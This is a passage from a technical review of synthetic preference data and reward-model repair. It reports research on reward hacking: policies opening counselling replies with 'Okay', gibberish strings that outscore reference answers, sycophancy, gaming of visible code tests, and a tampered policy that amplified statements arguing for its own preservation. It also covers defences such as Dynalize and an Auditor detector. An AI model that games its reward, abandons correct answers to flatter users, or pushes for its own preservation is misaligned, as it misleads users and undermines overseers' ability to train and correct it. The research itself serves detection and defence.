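Mistakes in synthetic labels are seldom random, which makes them more dangerous than these swaps. Suppose 8% of a developer's edits are mislabeled overall, but 60% of the corrections to drug doses are, because the critic relies on an outdated reference. The best margin for those dose pairs is log(0.4 / 0.6), or −0.41, so the reward model will score the wrong dose higher. If the test set has few questions about doses, the model's accuracy on it will barely change.

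The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs have them. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins, the smaller model reversed its ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the swaps were on the clearest pairs. Annotators and judges are also least reliable on close pairs.

Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the dataset that Crome builds on. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, and people found the bug only by reading the data, months after its release.

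### Why a filter for hard pairs collects mistakes

Developers often keep only the pairs that the current reward model gets wrong, and Crome uses a milder version of this filter. Such filters can quickly accumulate labelling mistakes.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 edited pairs and 8% are mislabelled, which is about the share of labels that annotators disagreed with in one sample of the tutoring pairs. The developer keeps only the pairs that the baseline model ranks against their labels, which are 15% of the correctly labelled pairs and 85% of the mislabelled ones. Suppose also that a separate judge is available, which removes 90% of the mislabelled pairs and wrongly removes 10% of the correctly labelled ones.

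| Checks applied | Good pairs left | Mislabelled pairs left | Share mislabelled | Good minus mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,200 | 800 | 8% | 8,400 |
| Baseline filter | 1,380 | 680 | 33% | 700 |
| Judge | 8,280 | 80 | 1% | 8,200 |
| Judge, then baseline filter | 1,242 | 68 | 5% | 1,174 |

The full dataset is fairly clean, but a third of the labels are wrong among the pairs kept by the filter alone. The last column roughly estimates how much a reward model can learn from each set, assuming that each wrong label cancels a right one. By that estimate, the 1,310 pairs that pass both checks are more useful than the 2,060 kept by the filter alone.

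If the judge's mistakes are independent of the baseline's, the two checks give the same result in either order. Filtering with the baseline first costs less because the judge reads only 2,060 pairs instead of 10,000, which may make human judges affordable.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. A judge with the same removal rates might make the same mistakes as the baseline. The 920 good pairs it wrongly removes would then all be among the 1,380 that the baseline gets wrong. The few mislabelled pairs it misses would be ones the baseline also misses, so the filter would drop them. The remaining 460 pairs would all be correctly labelled, so the dataset would look excellent even though the judge had removed two thirds of the useful pairs. Llama 405B would have been such a judge for Adv-RM's gibberish attacks, most of which it missed.

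A judge's accuracy on all 10,000 edits mostly reflects easy pairs that are never used in training. A developer can instead measure the judge on the pairs that pass the filter, using human labels for a few hundred of them.

### A test for editor artefacts

A correct label does not help if the reward model can predict it from the editor's habits. The most direct test is to train a classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones without showing it the prompt:

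1. Divide the pairs into training and test sets by prompt. Crome makes up to ten edits for one prompt, so a random split would put near-copies of the same text on both sides.
2. Give a small classifier one response at a time, with no prompt, and train it to predict whether the response is chosen or rejected.
3. On the test set, count how often it gives the chosen response of a pair the higher probability.
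4. Repeat the procedure on the same number of ordinary preference pairs, and compare.
5. Look at the words and features behind the classifier's decisions, fix the pairs, and run the test again.

Researchers in natural language inference, where a model predicts whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first, call the same problem hypothesis-only bias. Models could often get the answer from the hypothesis alone.

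An accuracy of 50% would mean that the classifier did no better than chance, but higher accuracy isn't always a sign of a fault, because some real differences in quality are visible without the prompt, such as a sentence that breaks off halfway. The comparison with ordinary pairs accounts for some of this, and so does the choice of classifier. A classifier that only counts words can't check whether kookaburras live in Korea, so if it picks the accurate version of a factual edit 80% of the time, it must be using something other than factual accuracy. Adversarial pairs are an exception because their flaws, such as gibberish and missing punctuation, are supposed to be visible.

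Detecting the editor is harmless if the editor's text appears equally often on both sides of the pairs, which was not quite true of the tutoring data. Running the test separately on each kind of edit is also useful, because two artefacts that point in opposite directions can cancel out in the combined result.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) reverses this test. It trains a decoder to recover the prompt from the response, on the reasoning that stock phrases and bullet points carry no information about what the user asked. GPT-4o-mini restyled chosen responses, and the best decoder distinguished the originals from the rewrites with 87.7% accuracy. That decoder was trained on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, and it beat one trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each. Training on several answers to the same question apparently helps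 a model separate their shared content from their style. Training the decoder took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

The language model that a reward model is built on can add to an artefact. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, even after allowing for their training data. A developer who builds a reward model on Qwen and also uses Qwen as the corrector therefore starts with a small bias towards the chosen responses.

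### Injected errors and natural ones

A pair can pass all these checks and still mistrain the reward model if its errors are not the kind that policies make. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* objects to altered responses because deliberately damaging a response produces "forced errors", which bias how mistakes look and where they occur.

The closest experiment tested policies rather than reward models. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small language models to notice their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program replaced one to four steps with wrong ones. Each wrong step was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

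To make the multiplication errors realistic, the researchers studied the mistakes such models made, like forgetting to carry a digit, and wrote the program to imitate them. They collected 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 injected errors for each. The injected errors included exact copies of at least 95% of the natural ones.

The models still failed to recognise most natural errors. Qwen2.5 noticed 94% of injected errors in Sudoku but only 8% of natural ones. For Gemma 3 on multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%. The best result came from Qwen2.5 on multiplication. It noticed 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, often repeating the same wrong step instead.

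Coverage was evidently not enough. The program placed errors at random, whereas a model's errors depend on the context, and the training did not teach the models to spot errors where they were inclined to make them. Asking a language model to write the errors did not solve the problem in early trials, because the errors were often implausible or the model's output explicitly identified them as mistakes.

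This may overstate the problem for reward models. A policy checking its own work has to reject a step it has just treated as correct, while a reward model is a separate network that may not have this weakness. The formal proofs described earlier give mixed evidence, since typical mistakes were much harder for Selene than small injected ones, but not for Claude Opus 4.5.

For tasks with checkable answers, a developer can collect natural errors. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* samples 32 responses to each prompt from one language model and checks them with unit tests or known answers. It generally drops prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses are correct, and pairs correct responses with incorrect ones from the rest. Because both responses in a pair come unedited from the same model, a reward model has no signs of editing to detect.

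The reward model trained on OffsetBias, whose wrong answers GPT-4 and Claude wrote on request, did well on this test, averaging 64% across five subjects against 61% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Its whole lead came from one subject, the programming test MBPP-Plus, where it scored 74% and Skywork 52%. On the other four, it averaged about a point less than Skywork. A rule that preferred the more verbose response scored 31% on MBPP-Plus, so the wrong programs were usually in the longer responses, and preferring the shorter response would score about 69%. The OffsetBias model may therefore have learned more about length than about faulty code from its training pairs.

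### Too few kinds of edit

Researchers have been training text classifiers on edited examples for longer than they have reward models. In this method, called counterfactual augmentation, people make the smallest change to an example that reverses its correct label, and the classifier trains on both versions.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted such edits by type. For natural language inference, they trained a separate classifier on each of the most common types, always with 1,400 training examples, and tested it on other types. The table shows percentage accuracy.

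| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: numbers changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75 | 75 | 74 | 69 |
| Edits that replace words | 80 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| Edits that insert words | 68 | 79 | 66 | 55 |

Each classifier improved on its own type of edit and got worse on the rest. When Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400, accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset rose. Adding more edits without more variety helped less, and at around 2,000 examples, ordinary ones became more useful than edited ones. In a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, however, edits that replaced words did help with several other types.

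Their explanation is that an edit makes everything it doesn't change look irrelevant. If "two children are eating" becomes "two children are drinking" and the label flips, the word "two" has appeared with both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore numbers.

That argument doesn't apply directly to a reward model, where a feature that both responses share keeps its weight, but a weaker form of the problem remains. Suppose an ordinary pair's chosen response is both more accurate and clearer, and each quality has a weight of 0.5. The margin is 1.0, and a training step of size 1 raises the clarity weight by 0.27. If training on edits has already raised the accuracy weight to 2.0, the margin is 2.5 and the same step raises the clarity weight by only 0.08.

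Human editors also fall into habits. Many reversed a sentence's meaning by adding "not", which strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. On test examples where that link misleads, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edits and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. An editor that always introduces factual errors by changing a number could similarly teach a reward model to distrust numbers. The classifier that can't see the prompt should catch this pattern.

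Another problem arises when the editor has to guess the circumstances behind a text. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. Most reviewers are straightforward, so an editor who reads a cheerful review assumes that the writer was pleased and writes a negative version to pair with it. But a sarcastic reviewer might sound cheerful after hating the product and neutral after liking it. The editor never writes the neutral version, so the classifier may still learn to treat neutral reviews differently.

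Mouli and colleagues prove that augmentation based on the most likely guess does not, in general, produce a classifier that ignores the unwanted feature. They propose making edits for every plausible reading instead. The same problem can arise with flattery. An editor told to remove flattery from "Your essay is excellent" will probably assume the praise is insincere and write something critical. Without edits that assume the essay is excellent, the reward model may learn to penalise praise.

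### How much synthetic data to add

The right number of added pairs depends on their purpose, and published recipes vary widely. Added pairs make up about 9% of the training data in REFORM and about 70% in both Crome and RRM. Adv-RM worked best with only about 1,000 added pairs.

A simple case shows why. Take 10,000 pairs of equally good responses that differ only in length, by the same amount each time, and suppose the longer one wins 6,000 of them. With length as its only feature, a reward model ends up with a weight of

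log(wins for the longer response / wins for the shorter one)

which is log(6,000 / 4,000), or 0.41. Adding 2,000 pairs in which the shorter response wins brings the weight to exactly zero. Adding 4,000 takes it to −0.29, and the model now penalises length. With 4,000 ties instead, each counting as half a win for either side, the weight falls to 0.29, and no number of ties would make it negative. Adding 4,000 edits that leave length alone doesn't change it at all.

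A developer therefore has to find the right amount of reversed labels by measuring the bias after each trial. Ties and clean edits are safer than reversed labels to use in large quantities, but if the total amount of training is fixed, adding them can still mean training on fewer ordinary pairs.

Any such trial needs a comparison with the same amount of additional ordinary data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples improved generalisation, but no more than a similar number of unedited ones. The edited examples sometimes made models less robust on difficult cases. Ordinary data also produced most of the gain in RewardExplainer's experiments on reward models.

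### Choosing pairs by their margin

*MARS*, by Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), spends the budget for synthetic data on pairs that the reward model finds hard to separate. In each round it paraphrases both responses of a pair, and every paraphrase inherits the original label. Pair i, with margin mᵢ, receives this share of the paraphrases:

exp(−τ|mᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(−τ|mⱼ|)

The sum runs over all pairs, and τ controls how strongly the budget favours close ones.

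The argument for this rests on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. For one pair with margin m, the curvature is proportional to σ(m) × σ(−m), a product that equals 0.25 when m is 0 and 0.045 when m is 3 or −3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, adding low-margin pairs raises the average curvature, which should make the weights easier to estimate. But swapping a pair's label changes only the sign of m and leaves the curvature the same, so the theorem would hold even if every label were wrong.

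Using |m| has a similar effect. A pair at −3, which the model confidently ranks the wrong way, gets as few paraphrases as one at +3, although its gradient is 20 times as large. This offers some protection against wrong labels, but it also means that *MARS* adds few paraphrases for the model's most serious errors, which are the pairs that Crome's filter and adversarial search look for.

In the experiments, *MARS* used 1,000 training pairs and produced 2,000 paraphrases per round, with τ set to 0.1. At that setting, close pairs get little priority. A pair with a margin of 3 receives 74% as many paraphrases as a pair with a margin of zero, and a pair with a margin of 30 would still receive 5% as many.

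The results fit this reading. Policies trained against the *MARS* reward models won 51–58% of comparisons with policies whose reward models used evenly spread paraphrasing. Five of those six win rates were between 51% and 53%, and even with 1,000 comparisons, each would have a standard error of 1.6 points. Against West-of-N, which makes pairs from the best and worst of several sampled responses, the *MARS* policies won 52–62%. The policies had about a billion parameters, and the judge was a language model with three billion parameters.

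*Less is More* (2025) gives the opposite advice for choosing DPO training data, and ranks a pair lower if any one source of reward gives it a low margin. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a low margin can mean either that the reward model missed a real difference or that the responses hardly differ. The margin alone can't show which is true of an ordinary pair, but the developer knows what changed in a verified edit, so a low margin there is good evidence of a blind spot.

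Developers can also keep close pairs in the data but give them a weaker label. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) uses soft labels, which give the chosen response a probability below 1, and an adaptive margin, which requires a wider gap in score when the preference is strong. Soft labels suit synthetic data well. If human checkers agree with 90% of the labels on one kind of edit, the developer can set the probability at 0.9, and training will stop pushing the scores apart once they differ by 2.2.

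### Retraining and testing with another editor

Continuing to train an existing reward model takes much less compute than starting again, but the results are less dependable. This approach failed when the data was only REFORM's new pairs, and it did worse than retraining in the hotel experiments. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues used it to repair finished models with little loss on RewardBench. *MARS* continues from the previous model in every round but keeps the original pairs in the data, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not compare with training from scratch. Fine-tuning on a mixture of old and new pairs is a reasonable way to test a batch before doing a full retraining if the batch proves useful.

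The test set should include pairs from an editor whose work was not used in training. Suppose a retrained model correctly ranks 90% of the training editor's held-out pairs and 75% of another editor's. The gap might come from an artefact, or the second editor might write subtler errors. Testing the old reward model on both sets can help separate these explanations. If it scored 60% on the training editor's pairs and 58% on the other editor's, retraining added 30 points on the first set and 17 on the second, so close to half of the apparent improvement probably depends on the editor.

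The second editor should come from a different model family from the first, and preferably from the reward model's base as well, because of the bias that Malik and colleagues measured. A few hundred human edits would be better still, because language models share many tendencies. Besides accuracy, the developer should compare the old and new models' margins on ordinary test pairs and how strongly their scores correlate with length, which revealed the damage in Wu's experiments when accuracy barely changed.

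## What policies exploit after the reward model is retrained

Pairs from a second editor are still a fixed test, and a policy in training can produce responses unlike any of them. A harder test of a repaired reward model is to train a new policy against it and track quality with a measure not used in training, such as a gold reward, an unrelated judge or human raters. If reward hacking still appears, the repair was incomplete. A matched run against the old reward model shows whether the repair changed anything.

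### A repaired reward model for counselling

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) reports this test in clinical counselling. The reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences between replies to a patient. The independent measure was MindEval, in which the policy counsels 50 simulated patients and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6.

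A policy trained against the original reward model reached 3.69 on MindEval and then fell to 3.37 by step 200, while its reward-model score kept rising. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a second task, creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The same patterns also began to appear in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

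The remedy that Baldo and colleagues propose, Dynalize, has a language model look for such habits during training and write a penalty for each. It wrote 20 in the counselling task. The flagged replies also gave the researchers material for new preference pairs, which they built in three steps:

1. Take the policy's replies from the training runs, with at least eight for each prompt.
2. As the chosen response, pick one that triggers no penalty and that the original reward model scores above the 75th percentile.
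3. As the rejected response, pick a reply to the same prompt that triggers at least one penalty.

A new reward model, trained on the original 30,000 or so pairs plus about 15,000 new ones, had a test accuracy of 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old model. During policy training against the new model, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing.

An ordinary test set may contain few of these exploits, so the repair could have worked even though accuracy did not change. Accuracy on held-out pairs of the new kind would be more useful, but Baldo and colleagues do not report it, so it is unclear whether the new reward model had learned to give the old exploits lower scores before the policy started training.

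Dynalize found 15 behaviours to penalise in the new run. Baldo and colleagues call them mostly different from the first 20, but the published descriptions overlap quite a lot.

| Found with the retrained reward model | Closest match on the original list |
|---|---|
| Asking several questions at once (two entries) | The same habit, once under an identical title |
| Restating the patient's words before a question (two entries) | The same habit |
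| Explaining the clinical rationale at length | Several entries about unrequested explanations |
| Tiny or stock sign-offs, such as "Night." (two entries) | None |
| Asking what the patient noticed in an exercise they haven't done yet | None |

At least five of the 15 are repeats, so retraining did not fully fix even the weaknesses it targeted. The tiny sign-offs look like an overcorrection. More than half of the original penalties mention added length, so the rejected replies were probably longer than the chosen ones, and the new reward model may have learned to favour short replies.

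The two lists are a rough guide to what changed, because a language model wrote both from small samples and a second run against the same reward model might have produced a different list too. Counting how often the new policy triggers the original 20 penalties would be a better comparison.

### Why these pairs may have taught so little

The way the pairs were selected probably weakened the repair. Every chosen reply came from the top quarter of the original model's scores, and the rejected reply did not have to outscore it. If the rejected replies had been spread evenly over the whole range, the original model would already have ranked 87.5% of the new pairs correctly, and correctly ranked pairs change the weights little. The real figure is probably lower, because flagged replies tend to score well.

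Selecting by the old score can also label a reply as the better one in a new pair when it uses an exploit that Dynalize hasn't listed yet. Such a reply can have a high score and no penalties, just as a good reply can.

Both replies came from policies in training, so the reward model could not learn an editor's style. But they were natural replies rather than minimal edits, so they could differ in many ways besides the penalised habit.

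Some of these habits may be impossible to fix with response pairs. Baldo and colleagues point out that one reply opening with "Okay" is harmless. The problem is that most replies open that way. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect repetition across conversations. It can only learn to give a lower score to every reply that opens with "Okay", which is a new bias.

The experiment also covers one domain, one round of retraining and one private dataset. It shows that a sizeable set of targeted pairs can fail to stop reward hacking, but better pairs or a second round might have done more.

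### Comparing other retraining results

Policies trained against Adv-RM's reward models kept improving for two to three times as long as those trained against ordinary ones. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments on real preference data, a policy trained against an ordinary reward model did best after about 80 steps, so the improvement would last for about 160 to 240 steps with Adv-RM. Quality might still fall after that, so this doesn't contradict the counselling result, because repairing a reward model can delay a decline without preventing it.

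Adv-RM also had several advantages. It searched for bad responses that the target reward model scored highly, then attacked the retrained model and repaired it again. The exploits it found were also cruder. Missing punctuation is a fault in almost any answer, so the label is clear and what the model learns applies to other prompts, but whether a counsellor should restate a patient's words depends on the conversation.

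In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called the Hacker to exploit a reward model, retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses, and then trained a fresh policy. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting visible code tests instead of solving the problem. The Auditor in the last row is a detector that cuts the reward for suspicious responses during training.

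| Reward used to train the policy | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Gaming | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Original reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

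Retraining on the Hacker's responses removed about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and length, and a little under half of the increase in gaming. It also lowered helpfulness by nearly nine points. These results are much better than those in the counselling experiment, but they cover only the exploits that the Hacker had been looking for, so a policy that had switched to a different exploit would appear fixed in this table.

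A more general fix is to train the reward model not to overestimate unfamiliar responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this through fine-tuning, and reports that policies trained against the resulting model resisted reward hacking even without a KL penalty. This could cover unlisted exploits that look unusual, but not ones that look ordinary, such as opening a reply with "Okay".

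### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The most extreme exploit so far is gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found by search. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored it far above GPT-5's reference answers, and all 800 strings beat the reference answer to the same prompt. Random tokens never did, so the reward model does not simply overrate anything strange. Strings from another version of the search averaged 33.64, still nearly twice the GPT-5 average, and a related reward model built on Qwen had the same weakness.

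The search had no KL penalty to keep its text near ordinary language. Whether a normal policy would ever write such text depends partly on how much that penalty would reduce its reward for doing so.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for a 133-token string that scored highly under an older reward model, Starling 7B. They then considered a policy that produced this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally. Its KL divergence would be 13.35 nats (units based on natural logarithms), but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. A policy could raise its score far more for the same divergence by choosing better ordinary responses.

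The newer gibberish gains much more reward. Starling's string added about 10 nats of KL divergence per token. At that rate, always answering a prompt with 2,048 tokens of gibberish would add about 20,600 nats and gain about 26 points over a GPT-5 answer. The gain exceeds the penalty only if the penalty weight τ is below about 0.0013. Published settings fall on both sides of that threshold. Beigi and colleagues used 0.05 in their final training stage, while a study of biased policies discussed below used 0.001. This comparison is rough because reward models score on different scales. The gibberish is also repetitive, and repetition is easy for language models to predict, so the actual divergence may be much lower.

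Even with a weak penalty, a policy would have trouble finding this text. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, and unfinished gibberish scores poorly. In the version of the search that averaged 33.64, strings cut off at 1,792 tokens scored about 7, and only the last 256 tokens raised them above 30. A policy that starts from sensible answers would have to produce a lot of low-scoring text before it reached the high-scoring strings.

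Developers can expect small patches of nonsense in ordinary training, but whole pages of it mainly from a deliberate attack. In Baldo and colleagues' creative-writing run, Dynalize had added a penalty for garbled fragments by step 15. Adv-RM found a reward model that accepted gibberish inside long, fluent answers.

Nobody appears to have tested an adversarially trained reward model on the new gibberish, and Zhang and colleagues leave training on it to future work. Adv-RM's attacker writes ordinary language with faults, so a reward model that resists that attacker could still fail on the gibberish.

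Kwa and colleagues also show when a KL penalty fails in principle. Let q(t) be the chance that the starting policy's response scores above t, and suppose training raises this chance to c/t. The average score then rises by at least about c, at a cost of roughly

(c/t) × log(c / (t × q(t)))

If q(t) shrinks exponentially, like e^(−t), the policy's divergence from its starting point stays close to c as t grows. If q(t) shrinks only like 1/t³, the divergence approaches zero. A policy can then raise its score by any amount while barely moving from its starting point, even if its responses are no better. Starling's scores for ordinary text appeared to follow the exponential case, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models' scores may not.

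*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes a policy more heavily for making a very rare response common. In the paper's experiments, which included token-level attacks, the Rényi penalty kept the reward model's scores closer to a gold reward than a KL penalty did.

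### Biases that the policy brings to the data

A policy can also introduce a bias before the reward model exists, because developers often build preference pairs from the policy's own responses. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately created such a policy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that it tended to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good response that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor response that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the fine-tuned model's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

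In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the chosen response mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. GPT-4.1 was not biased towards the word, since it preferred the version without it in 79.4% of pairs with otherwise similar content. The labels were sound, but a reward model trained on them preferred the "AI" version 76.9% of the time. Training with PPO or DPO then raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%.

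This is the same as the ordinary pair in the two-weight example, except that the word "AI" replaces length. The same procedure also amplified militarism, praise for Coca-Cola, and statements in which the model argued for its own preservation, although Hahm and colleagues tested these three only with best-of-N sampling.

Reward models designed to resist spurious features helped only partly. InfoRM, which restricts the information a reward model can use, kept the share of responses mentioning "AI" to 59%, but its policy beat the starting policy in only 64% of comparisons. RRM kept the share to 67%, and its policy won only 70% of comparisons. The policy trained with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, won more than 90% of comparisons, but all its responses mentioned "AI".

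RRM's result is disappointing because re-pairing should work best on artefacts that are visible without the prompt, such as a repeated word. Before re-pairing, pairs with "AI" only in the chosen response outnumbered the reverse by more than 300 to 1. Re-pairing reduced the ratio to about 2.5 to 1, which was still enough to favour the word. In another experiment, the bias appeared when just 5% of the pairs in an otherwise ordinary dataset had this pattern.

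Hahm and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model repeatedly on pairs from the latest policy. By the fifth round the bias grew much more slowly, but quality also improved much more slowly. By then, both responses mentioned "AI" in 64.5% of the pairs, and such pairs neither strengthen nor reverse the bias.

Even an unbiased reward model may not correct a policy that is already biased. Four public reward models preferred the version without "AI" in 70–87% of matched pairs. But when they picked the best of several responses from the biased policy, they chose more responses containing "AI" as the number of samples grew, because the policy's good responses were the ones with the word. This test used only best-of-N sampling, which can't select a good response without "AI" if the policy doesn't generate one. Reinforcement learning against an unbiased reward model might eventually teach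 the policy to write good responses without the word.

An editor could supply the missing combination by deleting the needless mentions of "AI" from a good response and labelling the two versions a tie. Hahm and colleagues did not try this, and someone would first have to notice the bias. Their detector can find suspicious prompts, but more than half of those it flagged were false alarms. They also leave open whether policies develop such a link between quality and bias without anyone training them to.

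### Acting while the policy trains

Dynalize doesn't need to predict an exploit in advance. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for flaws shared by the higher-scoring ones. It can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list, and the policy trains on

reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

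A penalty ends when the policy stops triggering it. The table compares the reward model with these penalties to the reward model alone, using MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench (maximum score 100) for creative writing.

| Task | Reward model alone: best | Reward model alone: step 200 | Dynalize: best | Dynalize: step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

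A developer who tracks quality could stop training at the best checkpoint, so the fairest comparison uses each method's best score. On that comparison, Dynalize's advantage is 0.23 in counselling and 3.2 in creative writing, about half its advantage at step 200. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, but two other judges confirmed the counselling result. Dynalize also did better than the reward model alone when Baldo and colleagues used the retrained reward model, so Dynalize and retraining can work together.

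Most of the added work is checking every response. With 512 responses per step, a run of 200 steps needs about 102,000 checks, plus about 40 calls to the larger model. Dynalize doesn't require retraining the reward model or restarting the policy. But it can act only after an exploit has appeared in several responses, and it will miss any fault that GLM 5.2 doesn't identify.

Adversarial Reward Auditing, Beigi and colleagues' method, prepares its defence beforehand. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability A that its quality is genuine. The Hacker learns to score highly without being caught, and the Auditor learns from the Hacker's attempts. Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on

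reward = reward-model score × A^γ

where γ is 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. In one test, genuine responses and exploits had almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor gave them average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, a typical genuine response keeps a reward of about 0.72 and a typical exploit only 0.04.

The multiplication penalizes a flagged response only if its score is positive. A score of −2 would rise to about −0.09. Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix where zero lies, so a developer would have to rescale the scores first.

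The Auditor did better than retraining on every measure in the earlier table and kept nearly all of the helpfulness. Training took about 72 hours on eight A40 graphics cards, or 576 GPU-hours, compared with 672 for Adv-RM on faster A100 cards. The Auditor needs access to the reward model's internal activity, so it cannot be used with reward models that a developer can only query for scores.

Because the Auditor is frozen, it may, like a retrained reward model, fail to detect an exploit unlike those in its training. An Auditor trained on sycophancy transferred well to length but was barely better than chance at detecting gaming in code. That Auditor reduced gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. Dynalize can add a penalty for a new kind of exploit during the run, but only after the policy has begun to learn the exploit.
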